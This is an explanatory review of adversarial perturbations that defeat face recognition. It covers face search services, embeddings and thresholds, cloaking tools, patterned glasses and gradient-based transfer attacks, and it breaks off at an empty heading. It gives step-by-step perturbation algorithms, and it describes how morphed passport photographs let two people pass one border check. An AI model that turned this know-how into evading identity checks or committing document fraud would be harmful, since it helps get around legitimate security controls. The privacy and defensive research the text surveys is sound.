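# Adversarial image perturbations against face recognition: threat models, access to the model and the cost in visible change

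## How face recognition matches photographs, and how small changes can mislead it

Adversarial perturbations against face recognition are changes that people make to photographs of themselves so that software no longer matches the pictures to them. They range from faint patterns spread over the pixels to obvious changes such as digital makeup. A program calculates the change to disrupt the recogniser, but friends should still recognise the person. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) traces the practice to Fawkes and LowKey, which alter people's pictures before they post them. The user is the person who alters the photographs to avoid recognition, and the operator is whoever collects photographs and runs the recognition system. These terms are safer than "attacker", which research papers sometimes use for the user and sometimes for the operator.

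### Face search on scraped photographs

Face search engines create much of the demand for these tools. Clearview AI, a US company, copies pictures of people from websites and social media into a database that its customers search by face. It has served foreign police and government agencies, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a notice from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. PimEyes offers the same kind of search to anyone. A visitor uploads one picture and within seconds gets a page of similar faces, with links to the sites where they appear. In Germany a subscription for up to 75 faces a day costs €32.90 a month, as Koever reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (2026) ("A ban that nobody enforces"), and the links will very probably lead to names, places of residence or employers.

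*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, adds two more motives: governments' growing use of the technology and its bias between demographic groups. It also points out that users want their pictures to stay useful. Somebody who puts a portrait on a personal website wants visitors to recognise the face and scrapers to get nothing from it, which rules out a black bar across the eyes.

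By October 2026, regulators and courts had stopped neither Clearview nor PimEyes. Clearview's database had grown from about 3 billion images in 2020 to more than 60 billion when US Customs and Border Protection arranged a one-year contract for 15 licences, to start in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and won a ruling in October 2025 that it had the power to do so. Clearview appealed, and a three-day hearing at the Court of Appeal began on 19 October 2026, as Rijo reported in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). In the United States, a federal appeals court rejected a class settlement with Clearview over a procedural problem, but found nothing inherently wrong with the lack of any order restraining the company's conduct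 (Hamilton, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited AI systems that build or expand face databases by untargeted scraping. PimEyes was still online in October 2026, however, and the German regulator that became responsible for enforcing the ban that summer would not tell Koever whether it had opened proceedings. Even if fully enforced, the ban would spare databases that predate it unless someone expands them by such scraping, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Hamburg data protection authority considers PimEyes unlawful but has sent it only an information letter, according to *No action taken against PimEyes* by noyb, a privacy group that supports a lawsuit against the authority.

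Altering photographs is appealing because it requires no action by a regulator and no access to the operator's system. Whether it works depends on how the system processes the photographs.

### From photograph to embedding

A modern recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares these lists rather than the photographs pixel by pixel. Several steps before the embedding is computed form the front end.

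A detector first finds the face in the picture, then locates five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Next, the software rotates, resizes and shifts the picture so that the landmarks fall as close as possible to fixed positions in a template. This step, called alignment, puts a tilted head upright and brings the eyes to nearly the same place in every picture. Finally, the software crops the picture to the template, leaving a square of 112 by 112 pixels in the standard arrangement that Parlayıcı and colleagues describe.

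That square is so small that a face 600 pixels wide in a photograph shrinks more than fivefold, and much of the detail a viewer sees on a screen never reaches the network. Any change the user has made goes through the same steps, so researchers who skip these steps when testing altered pictures can report misleading rates of protection.

The feature extractor, a neural network, receives the square and computes the embedding, typically a few hundred numbers. Training determines what these numbers measure, and none of them stands for the length of the nose or the distance between the eyes. The network is trained to place embeddings of one person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) names two landmark methods for doing this, FaceNet and ArcFace. FaceNet is trained on triplets, each made up of two photographs of one person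 and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the embeddings of the two pictures of the same person are closer to each other than to the stranger's by at least a fixed margin. ArcFace, the recogniser that researchers on face privacy use most, adds a penalty during training to the angle between a face's embedding and the direction that represents that person's identity. To succeed, the network must then group each person's embeddings more tightly than plain classification would require.

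Training an extractor takes millions of labelled faces, so many operators buy or license a finished one, as Wenger and colleagues report. The operator can then easily add a new person by running their labelled photographs through the front end and the extractor and storing the embeddings with the name. The network can therefore recognise people who never appeared in its training data, and one labelled photograph is enough to make a person findable. The labelled photographs form the reference set, or gallery, and a new picture whose subject the system tries to identify is called the probe.

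### Similarity, threshold and false-accept rate

To compare two embeddings, most systems use cosine similarity. If the embeddings are *a* and *b*, the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. If the lists are pictured as arrows, the measure depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

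Two photographs of the same person never have a similarity of exactly 1, because light, age and expression all change the embedding. The operator therefore sets a match threshold and declares a match whenever the similarity is above it. The operator chooses this threshold based on the false-accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly declares a match. Suppose an operator will tolerate a rate of 1%. The operator computes the similarity for 100,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people, sorts the results from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold just below the thousandth value. If that value is slightly above 0.28, the threshold is 0.28, and the system wrongly accepts 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs.

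Suppose a user has one photograph in the reference set and the system receives another as a probe. The two have a similarity of 0.62 (these numbers are invented), which is above the threshold of 0.28, so the system declares a match. Even if the user alters the second photograph before anyone submits it and the similarity drops to 0.35, the system still declares a match. The alteration prevents a match only if it lowers the similarity below 0.28.

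In the same example, lowering the similarity from 0.62 to 0.28 widens the angle between the two embeddings from about 52 degrees to about 74. The alteration therefore has to turn the picture's embedding by at least 22 degrees, and by more if it doesn't turn it directly away from the reference photograph's embedding. An embedding turned by 22 degrees still has a similarity of 0.93 to the original. A recogniser may therefore score the altered picture as very similar to the original, yet fail to match it to a different photograph of the same person.

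A stricter threshold makes a system easier to evade. If the operator tolerates only one false match in a thousand pairs, the threshold rises, say to 0.36, and the altered copy at 0.35 no longer matches. The system also misses some unaltered pictures, such as a blurred snapshot of the right person at 0.33. Each threshold is specific to one system. Changing the extractor or the front end changes the distribution of similarities, so a threshold taken from another system may match far more or far fewer strangers than its nominal rate suggests.

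### Verification and identification

Systems use this comparison for verification and identification. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face before it unlocks, and needs only one comparison. Identification looks for the person in the reference set whom the probe shows. The system compares the probe with every stored embedding and returns the name attached to the closest one if the similarity passes the threshold. Wenger and colleagues treat verification as the special case in which the reference set holds a single person. They observe that verification normally has that person's consent, which is why most protective tools target identification.

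At the same threshold, a larger reference set produces more false matches. With a false-accept rate of 1%, a search through photographs of a million strangers would return about 10,000 wrong matches, and a search through 60 billion photographs would return about 600 million. No operator could use such a result, so operators have to set a far stricter threshold or show a short ranked list and leave the judgement to a person. The PimEyes results page is close to the second approach.

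A success rate from verification tests does not directly measure how well an altered photograph protects the user from a search engine, because the engine ranks photographs by similarity. An altered photograph with a similarity score of 0.27 fails a threshold of 0.28, but it can still top the list if no stranger in the reference set scores above 0.25. In a very large collection, a photograph scoring 0.40 passes the threshold but may rank below hundreds of strangers who happen to score higher.

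### Perturbations, budgets and the sensitivity of networks

A perturbation is the change that the user adds to the photograph. If *x* is the original picture and *δ* the perturbation, the user posts *x* + *δ*. Digital pictures usually store each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget limits the size of the change, most commonly by capping the change to any single value. With a budget of 16 out of 255, about 6% of the full range, a red value of 200 may end up anywhere from 184 to 216. The cap does not restrict how the changes are arranged, although a smooth shift in brightness can be much harder to notice than speckle of the same strength. Makeup and other deliberately visible alterations do not fit this kind of limit well.

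An experiment by Parlayıcı and colleagues shows how much the budget matters. They perturbed 300 portraits with MI-FGSM, a standard method that builds up the change in many small steps, and then put the results through realistic detection, alignment and cropping. They counted an attack as successful when the altered picture's similarity to its original fell below the match threshold. Averaged over four recognisers, the success rate was about 0.5% at a budget of 8, about 37% at 16 and about 91% at 32. The recogniser that judged each picture was not used to compute its perturbation. The rise is steep because similarity can fall a long way without changing the outcome, until a small further drop takes many pictures below the threshold.

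A change of 6% per value can move a face to the far side of the threshold, even though a person looking at the picture sees some grain at most. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The square that enters the network holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. As a simplification, assume that changing any one of them by the full budget shifts the similarity by the same tiny amount, up or down. If the changes are random, as in ordinary camera noise, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 194 times that amount, 194 being the square root of 37,632. If every change is chosen to push the similarity down, the total is 37,632 times that amount, which makes the chosen pattern roughly 194 times as effective as noise of the same strength. A real network is more complicated than a sum, but over small changes it behaves enough like one for the comparison to hold roughly. The user's program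 finds the right directions by calculating how the output of some recognition model responds to each value.

The other part of the explanation is the training. It rewards the network for using any regularity that separates the people in its photographs, including faint textures that no person would use to tell two faces apart. The network does not learn to ignore patterns that cameras rarely produce, because those patterns rarely appear in the training data. People recognise a face mostly by its broad shapes and shading, and overlook fine grain. Researchers have not settled how much of the effect comes from the arithmetic and how much from the training, but both accounts explain why a network that works well on a grainy snapshot can fail on a much cleaner picture that somebody has altered on purpose.

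## Threat models: who alters which photograph, and what counts as success

Whether an altered photograph protects anyone depends on more than the size of the perturbation. The same cloak, a perturbation that the user adds before posting, may work when the operator receives the picture as a probe and fail when the picture is one of ten in the reference set. Security researchers write such conditions down in a threat model, which states what each side can do, knows and wants. For photographs altered against face recognition, a threat model has to answer four questions:

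- Which images can the user alter? Some users control every picture of themselves that goes online. Others control only their own appearance in front of somebody else's camera.
- What does the user know of the model? The answer ranges from every weight in the network to nothing at all.
- What does the operator know of the alteration? An operator may be unaware of it, or may have downloaded the same tool and trained the recogniser to withstand it.
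- What outcome counts as success? The user may want to match nobody, to match a chosen other person, or merely not to match themselves.

Wenger and colleagues found that designers of anti-recognition tools generally assume that the user has no special access to the recogniser, and that the operator works at scale and is not targeting that user in particular. An operator who is targeting a particular person can hire a private investigator, and a cloak is unlikely to help against that.

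### Evasion and poisoning

In evasion, the user alters the image that a finished system will process. In poisoning, the user alters pictures that the operator will train on or enrol in the reference set, so that the system misidentifies later, unaltered photographs. Two searches with the same pair of pictures show the difference. One picture is a profile photograph that a woman cloaked before posting, and the other is a snapshot that a stranger took of her in the street, which she could not alter.

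Suppose a news site has published the street snapshot with her name, and the operator has scraped it into the reference set. Someone finds the cloaked profile picture on an anonymous dating account and submits it as the probe. This is evasion. If *p* is the profile picture, *δ* its perturbation, *f* the feature extractor, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the references stored under her name and *t* the match threshold, the cloak prevents a match when

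max over *i* of cos(*f*(*p* + *δ*), *f*(*r*ᵢ)) < *t*

A single perturbation must prevent one picture of a person from matching any of her photographs in the reference set. Old unaltered pictures of her online do not defeat the method, because it already assumes that the reference photographs are accurate.

Now swap the roles. The cloaked profile picture sits in the reference set under her name, and the stranger submits the street snapshot. She has no control over the probe *p*, so her protection depends entirely on the perturbations *δ*ᵢ in the references:

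max over *i* of cos(*f*(*p*), *f*(*r*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ)) < *t*

A single unaltered reference can undo this protection. If nine cloaked pictures score 0.15 against the snapshot and one forgotten picture from a friend's wedding album scores 0.58, a system with a threshold of 0.28 finds her through the wedding picture.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so with one picture on each side the two searches would produce the same number. They differ in who acts last. A user who evades can study the operator's system before choosing an alteration to suit it, while a user who cloaks references has to commit before the operator scrapes them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) bases its case against poisoning on that order of moves.

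A photograph used in a search can also become a reference later. Wenger and colleagues report that US Customs and Border Protection adds photographs of foreign travellers taken at entry points to a larger government database as references. A photograph altered to evade one search may therefore become a poisoned reference for the next. The evasion tools in their survey did not account for this possibility.

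### Poisoning that trains nothing

The word "poisoning" comes from attacks on training, in which somebody corrupts the data that a network learns from. It fits the street search badly if the operator has bought a finished extractor and uses it only to look up the nearest reference. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe their setting as "training-only clean-label" poisoning, meaning that the user alters only training pictures and that people can still see whom these show. In their main experiments, however, the extractor's weights stay fixed and the system only looks up the nearest reference. The "training set" is therefore the reference set, and the cloak perturbs the reference side of a comparison.

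Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested a setup in which the operator adds a layer on top of the extractor and fine-tunes the resulting classifier on labelled pictures, so the altered pictures influence what the classifier learns about the user. They consider this setup less typical of large-scale systems, where the operator has no explicit list of everyone the system should recognise.

The distinction affects how many people have to take part. One person's holiday pictures have little effect on an extractor trained on millions of faces. According to Wenger and colleagues, most methods for corrupting an extractor need control of much of the training data, and one of them works when its designers can alter the entire dataset. Even then, an operator who notices the corruption can discard the data and train on something else. A user who cloaks reference photographs can act alone, because the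 system computes each embedding separately and the cloak has to shift only the entries under one name. But the cloak does no lasting damage to the recogniser, since the operator can install another extractor and compute new embeddings from the same stored photographs.

### Sorting the tools by the stage they disrupt

Wenger and colleagues classify tools by the stage of the recognition system they act on. They separate tools that corrupt an extractor from tools that corrupt references, although papers describe both as poisoning.

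| Stage of the system | What the tools do | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Keep scrapers and cameras from getting a usable picture | Download limits on websites, lasers pointed at cameras | Websites have to help, and cameras are everywhere |
| Preparing images | Keep the detector from finding the face, or replace the face with an invented one | Patterned T-shirts, heavy makeup, synthetic faces | The clothes look odd, and an invented face no longer resembles the user |
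| Training the extractor | Spoil the pictures that the network learns from | Pictures with added noise that makes them "unlearnable" | Users need control of much of the data |
| Building the reference set | Shift the embeddings stored under the user's name | Fawkes, LowKey | The operator may already hold unaltered pictures |
| Matching the probe | Shift the embedding of the picture under examination | Patterned glasses, cloaked uploads | Each alteration protects only once |

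Tools that act on image preparation and on matching were the most common. Wenger and colleagues found that 7 of 30 proposals assumed full access to the operator's system, which they call often unrealistic, and that only 12 had been tested against at least one recogniser in real use. They also rated each class of tool on properties that users would care about, and found that only tools that alter the probe fully cope with unaltered pictures already online. Tools that act on collection or preparation have the advantage of not affecting other people, whereas a tool that makes the system misidentify the user may cause it to name somebody else. No class offered lasting protection as recognisers improve.

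*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, is organised around how photographs are misused rather than around the recogniser. It covers five kinds of misuse: recognition, unauthorised training, manipulation by image generators, automated abuse of websites, and circulation without attribution. Only the first two concern face recognition directly. The survey groups Fawkes and LowKey with patterned glasses as "privacy filters" against recognition, and puts methods that spoil training data in a separate family. This is consistent with the point that cloaked reference photographs are not used to train a model. But the "privacy filters" include both altered probes and altered references, so readers have to check each paper to find out which photograph the user must control.

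Zhang and colleagues also grade every method on three scales, two of which correspond to questions in a threat model. "Transferability" records what the user knows of the model. "Adaptability" is meant to record which countermeasures a method has survived, from none, through routine steps such as compression, to deliberate attempts by an operator to defeat it. The third scale, deployment readiness, grades the evidence, from laboratory tests to sustained use. But in the table of privacy filters, the adaptability column mostly reads "non-interactive", with a few entries for filters that adjust to the picture or that an authorised person can reverse, so it does not show what an informed operator could do to the filters. Across all five families, Zhang and colleagues find that researchers have tested most protections mainly against operators who adapt little or not at all.

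### Patterned glasses and other wearables

A user who cannot edit the photograph can still change what the camera captures. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed colourful patterns on eyeglass frames and wore them in front of a camera. In their threat model, the wearer cannot tamper with training data, can alter only their own appearance and, in the main experiments, knows the recogniser's architecture and every weight. The wearer also wants to go unnoticed by bystanders and, if challenged, to be able to blame a failed match on chance.

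Sharif and colleagues distinguished dodging, where the wearer wants the system to identify them as anyone else, from impersonation, where they want to be identified as one particular person. Three of the researchers, wearing the eyeglass frames themselves, each dodged at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

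These results come from an earlier kind of recogniser. Sharif and colleagues had to train their own networks to recognise the wearers, because evasion can only be tested on a system that already recognises the person. One network was trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. For each picture, such a network assigns a probability to every person on its list, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and selects the most probable person. The experiment showed that a pattern confined to the frames can cause recognition errors when the wearer is photographed by a real camera. It did not test such a pattern against a system that searches among millions of people and whose weights the wearer has never seen.

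Later designers moved the pattern to hats, fabric masks, bandages and light projected onto the face. Wei and colleagues describe a 3D-printed mesh worn on the face that got past two phones, two access control systems and four commercial services for detecting fake faces. Any such pattern must still work after the lens, sensor noise and compression have altered it, at whatever angle and in whatever light the camera captures it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that the designs also tend to require fabrication, special equipment or a separate calculation for each wearer. The user has to keep the pattern on wherever there might be a camera, which is a burden in everyday life.

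### Dodging, impersonation and the passport photograph

On a closed list with one answer per picture, impersonation takes care of dodging, because a system that names Clive Owen has not named the wearer. A system with a match threshold works differently, since it compares the picture with each person separately. Let *u* be a reference photograph of the user and *v* one of the person to be impersonated. The altered picture *x* + *δ* dodges if

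cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*u*)) < *t*

and impersonates if

cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*v*)) > *t*

Either condition can hold without the other, so *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) describes a user's goal with two lists, one of people the picture should match and one of people it should not. Its example for the second list is a lawyer whom a company allegedly kept out of its venues with face recognition because the lawyer's firm represented clients suing it. The lawyer has to avoid matching their own photograph and those of colleagues who may also be barred, so being mistaken for "anyone else" is not enough.

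Altered passport photographs show even more clearly why separate lists are needed. *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2020) explains that applicants in many countries supply their own picture, and that an activist group obtained a passport with a morph, a portrait that blends two faces. A traveller who wants to use a morph needs an accomplice, ideally one who looks similar. The accomplice applies for a passport with the morph and gives the finished passport to the traveller. At the border, the gate compares the traveller's face with the stored picture.

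The issuing office must accept the morphed picture as a portrait of the applicant, and the gate must accept it as a portrait of the traveller. *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020) reports that either person can use the document to cross the border. Dodging would defeat the attack, since the office might reject a picture that no longer resembled the applicant. As with a cloaked profile picture, the altered image is the reference, and again nobody trains anything. The authorities can respond by taking the photograph themselves when the person applies, which *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) recommends because it removes the applicant's control of the image.

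In another scenario from Nazari and colleagues, a wanted criminal applies for a licence through an online form. The criminal wants the software both to match the photograph to the victim (impersonation) and not to match it to the applicant (dodging), while a human clerk still recognises the applicant.

### Matching someone else while still matching oneself

A morph is designed to match two people. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that pictures computed only to impersonate often match two people by accident. They call a picture that the system can match to two people a multi-identity sample.

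The angles between embeddings show why. Suppose the user's and the target's embeddings are at right angles, which is roughly true of many pairs of strangers, and the threshold is a similarity of 0.28, or about 74 degrees. A perturbation turns the user's embedding straight towards the target's. After 16 degrees, the embedding is within 74 degrees of the target's, and the system begins to match the picture to the target. It keeps matching the picture to the user until the embedding has turned 74 degrees, so between 16 and 74 degrees it matches the picture to both people. In this example, the operator can remove the overlap only by raising the threshold above 0.71, the similarity of an embedding halfway between the two to either one.

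With full access to the recogniser, the user's program can keep altering the picture until its embedding is far from the user's and nearly coincides with the target's. On a recogniser the program has not used, the same perturbation usually turns the embedding less, and may turn it more than 16 degrees but nowhere near 74.

Zhou and colleagues computed impersonating perturbations on one recogniser, MobileFace, with a budget of 10 out of 255, and set thresholds that admit one false match in a thousand pairs. On MobileFace itself, 99.2% of the pictures no longer matched the user. On recognisers not used in the computation, an average of 25.6% of the pictures matched the target, but only 2.2% on IR152 and 18.2% on FaceNet no longer matched the user.

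Optimising for both impersonation and dodging helped a little, raising the shares of pictures that no longer matched the user to 3.9% and 26.5%. Zhou and colleagues then erased the weakest parts of each perturbation and filled the gaps with changes that favour dodging. This raised the shares to 5.4% and 32.5% without reducing impersonation, though nearly 95% of the pictures still matched the user on IR152.

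This set-up probably makes dodging look harder than it would be in a search, because the budget is small and Zhou and colleagues define dodging by comparison with the unaltered original of the same picture. A different photograph of the user would be less similar to begin with. Even so, a picture that matches a stranger may still match its owner.

That assumption matters because papers on facial privacy present their main results as impersonation rates, as Parlayıcı and colleagues observe. Suppose a paper reports that 75% of altered portraits matched a chosen stranger. All of those portraits might still match the user as well, and so give no protection. Some of the remaining 25% might match nobody at all, which is the result most users want. The protection rate can therefore be lower or higher than the impersonation rate. On a results page like that of PimEyes, a successful impersonation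 may only add a stranger's pictures to the user's own.

The stranger who is impersonated may also have to explain a match to the police or an employer. Wei and colleagues therefore require that a protected face match neither its owner nor anybody else. A paper that claims to protect privacy needs to report the dodging rate, preferably measured against other photographs of the same person, and to specify whether the altered picture served as the probe or as the reference. An impersonation rate alone is the right measure when the threat is a forger applying for a passport.

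## Access to the model: white-box, black-box and transfer

A program that alters a photograph must work out which pixel values to raise and which to lower, and this depends on the recogniser. With white-box access, the user has the model's weights and can calculate how changing each pixel affects the output. With black-box access, the user can at most submit pictures and look at the output. A similarity score with three decimals gives the user much more information than "no match", and many systems show the user nothing at all.

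### What an ordinary user can see

| What the user can see | How the user can compute a perturbation | Where this occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of the deployed model | Calculate the effect of each pixel directly | The operator runs a published model and the user knows which |
| Similarity scores | Change the picture slightly and watch the score | Face comparison services sold to software developers |
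| Only "match" or "no match" | Search for the point where the answer flips | Phones that unlock by face, access gates |
| Nothing | Compute the perturbation on another model | Clearview AI, police systems |

An ordinary user facing Clearview or a police system is in the last row, because only customers and officers can run a search. PimEyes falls between the rows because anyone can submit a picture, but it returns a page of similar faces rather than scores. Commercial comparison services return scores, but the operator the user fears may not be using any of them.

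Zhang and colleagues add a "gray-box" level, at which the user knows a shared component of the system, such as a public extractor. Some users may have this access without realising it. If the operator chose an extractor that anybody can download, the user's program may happen to contain the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the level of access has different implications for protection than for security testing. An engineer testing whether a recogniser is secure learns most from a white-box attack, since a system that withstands it will probably withstand weaker ones. For a user seeking protection, white-box access is the easiest case, and success there is little evidence that a perturbation will work against a service whose weights no outsider has seen.

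### Computing a perturbation from the weights

Suppose the user has the extractor *f* and wants to alter photograph *x* within a budget *ε*. The usual objective is to find the perturbation *δ* that makes the altered picture's embedding as dissimilar as possible from the original's:

minimise cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + *δ*)), with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

No formula gives the best *δ* directly, so the program approaches it in small steps:

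1. It starts from a faint random perturbation. An unaltered picture has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, which is the maximum, so the slope there is zero in every direction and gives the program nothing to follow.
2. It runs *x* + *δ* through the network and computes the similarity.
3. It computes the gradient *g*, a list that gives the slope for each pixel value: how fast the similarity would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, yields all the slopes in one pass backwards through the layers.
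4. It takes a signed step, *δ* ← *δ* − *α* sign(*g*). Every value with a positive slope goes down by the step size *α*, and every value with a negative slope goes up by the same amount.
5. It projects the result back into the budget by cutting any entry of *δ* larger than *ε* back to *ε*, and any entry below −*ε* back to −*ε*. It also keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255.
6. It returns to step 2 and repeats, often dozens of times.

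With a budget of 16 and a step size of 2, nine upward steps would take a red value from 200 to 218, and the projection returns it to 216. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255.

The program uses only the sign of the slope, not its size, because the limit applies to each value separately. Moving one value by the full 16 doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the program moves them all, even those with a tiny slope. *AdvCloak* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) traces the technique to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, and its successor I-FGSM, which takes many small ones.

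The operator will usually compare the altered picture with other photographs of the user, so these can serve as reference points as well as the original. In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe a program that increases the average distance between the altered picture's embedding and those of all the user's available photographs. They found this more effective than moving away from the photographs' average embedding.

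### A linear example

A recogniser whose score is simply a weighted sum of the pixel values puts a number on the combined effect of many tiny changes:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Let the input have the usual 112 × 112 × 3 values, so *n* = 37,632. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, let the weights have an average size of 0.001, and let the budget be 8/255. The slope for each value is simply its weight. A program that knows the weights lowers every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. The score falls by

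37,632 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.18

Each value contributes only about 0.00003. If the score were a cosine similarity, a fall of 1.18 would be more than enough to lower it from a perfect match to the level of two unrelated faces.

The slopes of a real recogniser change as the picture changes, so the program recalculates them after every step. The similarity also cannot fall below −1. The example further assumes that the program has the sign of all 37,632 weights, which a user without access to the model does not know.

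### Why a perturbation can work on a model it was not computed on

A user without the weights can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and rely on transfer, the perturbation's success against a different model. The linear example shows how similar the two models have to be. Let *p* be the share of weights for which the surrogate has the same sign as the deployed model. Changes with the right sign lower the score and the others raise it, so if all the weights are equally large, the score falls by

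(2*p* − 1) × 1.18

If the surrogate agrees on half the signs, as expected by chance, the score does not change. In the example from the first section, the similarity had to fall by 0.34, from 0.62 to 0.28, which would require the surrogate to agree on about 64% of the signs. With a budget of 16/255, 57% would be enough.

The surrogate can therefore be a fairly poor copy of the target model. A larger perturbation budget makes up for a poorer copy, but it also makes the change easier to see. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) notes that people can see such perturbations, especially when the person making them has no access to the model.

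Two recognisers agree to some extent because their developers trained them for the same task on broadly similar faces, but how much they agree depends on what else they share. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes transfer as easier between networks with the same architecture and different training data than between networks with different architectures. Even good recognisers differ in which parts of a face they use. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports that both decisive and auxiliary features are specific to each model.

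Computing a perturbation over more steps can make it transfer less well, because it increasingly exploits details of the surrogate that no other model shares. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the architecture, by analogy with a network that memorises its training pictures. Most methods for improving transfer try to prevent this overfitting.

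### The leave-one-out test and four ways to improve transfer

Researchers usually measure transfer with a leave-one-out test. Parlayıcı and colleagues describe the standard version, which uses four public recognisers: IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Researchers compute the perturbations on three of them and test the altered pictures on the fourth. They repeat this until they have tested on each model once, then average the four success rates.

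The test already includes one way to improve transfer, which is to use several surrogates at once. With *K* surrogates, the program minimises the average similarity:

(1/*K*) × [cos(*f*₁(*x*), *f*₁(*x* + *δ*)) + … + cos(*f*ₖ(*x*), *f*ₖ(*x* + *δ*))]

A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one surrogate network lowers only that network's term in the sum, so the program favours patterns that work on all of them. These patterns exploit weaknesses that the surrogates share, which an unknown model is more likely to have too.

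The other three methods change how the program uses the gradient:

- **Momentum (MI-FGSM).** The program keeps a running total *m* of past gradients and steps according to its sign: *m* ← *μm* + *g*/‖*g*‖₁, then *δ* ← *δ* − *α* sign(*m*). The factor *μ* sets how much of the past it keeps, and dividing by ‖*g*‖₁, the sum of the slopes' sizes, gives each step's gradient equal weight. Slopes that flip from step to step cancel out, and those that persist build up.
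- **Random resizing (DI-FGSM).** Before each gradient calculation, the program shrinks or enlarges the picture by a random amount and pads the edges. A pattern that works only at one exact size gains little from this.
- **Smoothed gradients (TI-FGSM).** The program blurs the gradient before it takes the signed step, which approximates averaging over many slightly shifted copies of the picture. The resulting perturbation consists mostly of soft patches and contains little fine speckle.

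Parlayıcı and colleagues compared MI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and DI-FGSM on 300 portraits, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, 50 steps, and realistic face detection and alignment. Against the model not used to compute the perturbations, MI-FGSM succeeded on 38.3% of the portraits, TI-FGSM on 46.8% and DI-FGSM on 64.3%. When they instead shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, as many papers do, the order was the same but DI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM fell from 26 percentage points to 15. DI-FGSM's random resizing therefore helps partly because it prepares the perturbation for different preprocessing, in addition to any help it gives against a different network.

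Face-Off uses a cruder method. It computes a perturbation *δ* and multiplies it by a factor *α* greater than 1, so the user posts *x* + *αδ*. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this improved transfer and shortened the calculation. In the linear example, multiplying by 1.5 makes the score fall 1.5 times as far, whatever the share of matching signs, but it also makes every pixel change 1.5 times as large.

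### More surrogates from the same material

Few good recognisers are public, so several research groups derive extra surrogates from those that are. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) addresses attacks that get no feedback from the deployed system. Its method, DFANet, randomly switches off parts of the surrogate's intermediate results at each step, so one network behaves like a series of slightly different ones.

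Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) train new surrogates in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They presented their method, diverse parameters augmentation, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. The method first runs two rounds of training, one starting from a recogniser's published weights and the other from random weights. Developers seldom publish the "head", the final layer that sorts training faces by identity, so both rounds start with a random one. The program saves copies of the network during training and uses them all as surrogates. If each round made nine passes through the training data, the method's rule for choosing copies would give nine surrogates, consisting of the original and the copies saved after passes 1, 4, 7 and 9 of each round.

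In the second stage, the program makes each surrogate harder to fool by adding small changes to the network's intermediate results that work against the perturbation. The perturbation then has to become effective enough to overcome them. Zhou and colleagues report that the method transferred better than the leading alternatives.

However, their objective is impersonation, and an altered picture that matches a chosen stranger may still match the user. The method also requires a large set of labelled faces and enough computing power to train two networks. A company or university could do this training once for everyone who uses its tool, but few people could do it at home.

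A surrogate can be a model trained for a task other than face recognition. *Sibling-Attack* (2023) combines a face recogniser with a network trained to identify facial attributes, and tests the altered pictures on the commercial services Face++ and Microsoft. Attributes around the mouth helped the attack less than those elsewhere on the face. The perturbations show the outline of a face and some of its features, which suggests that the attribute task shifts the changes towards regions that many recognisers use.

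### Spending the budget on the face

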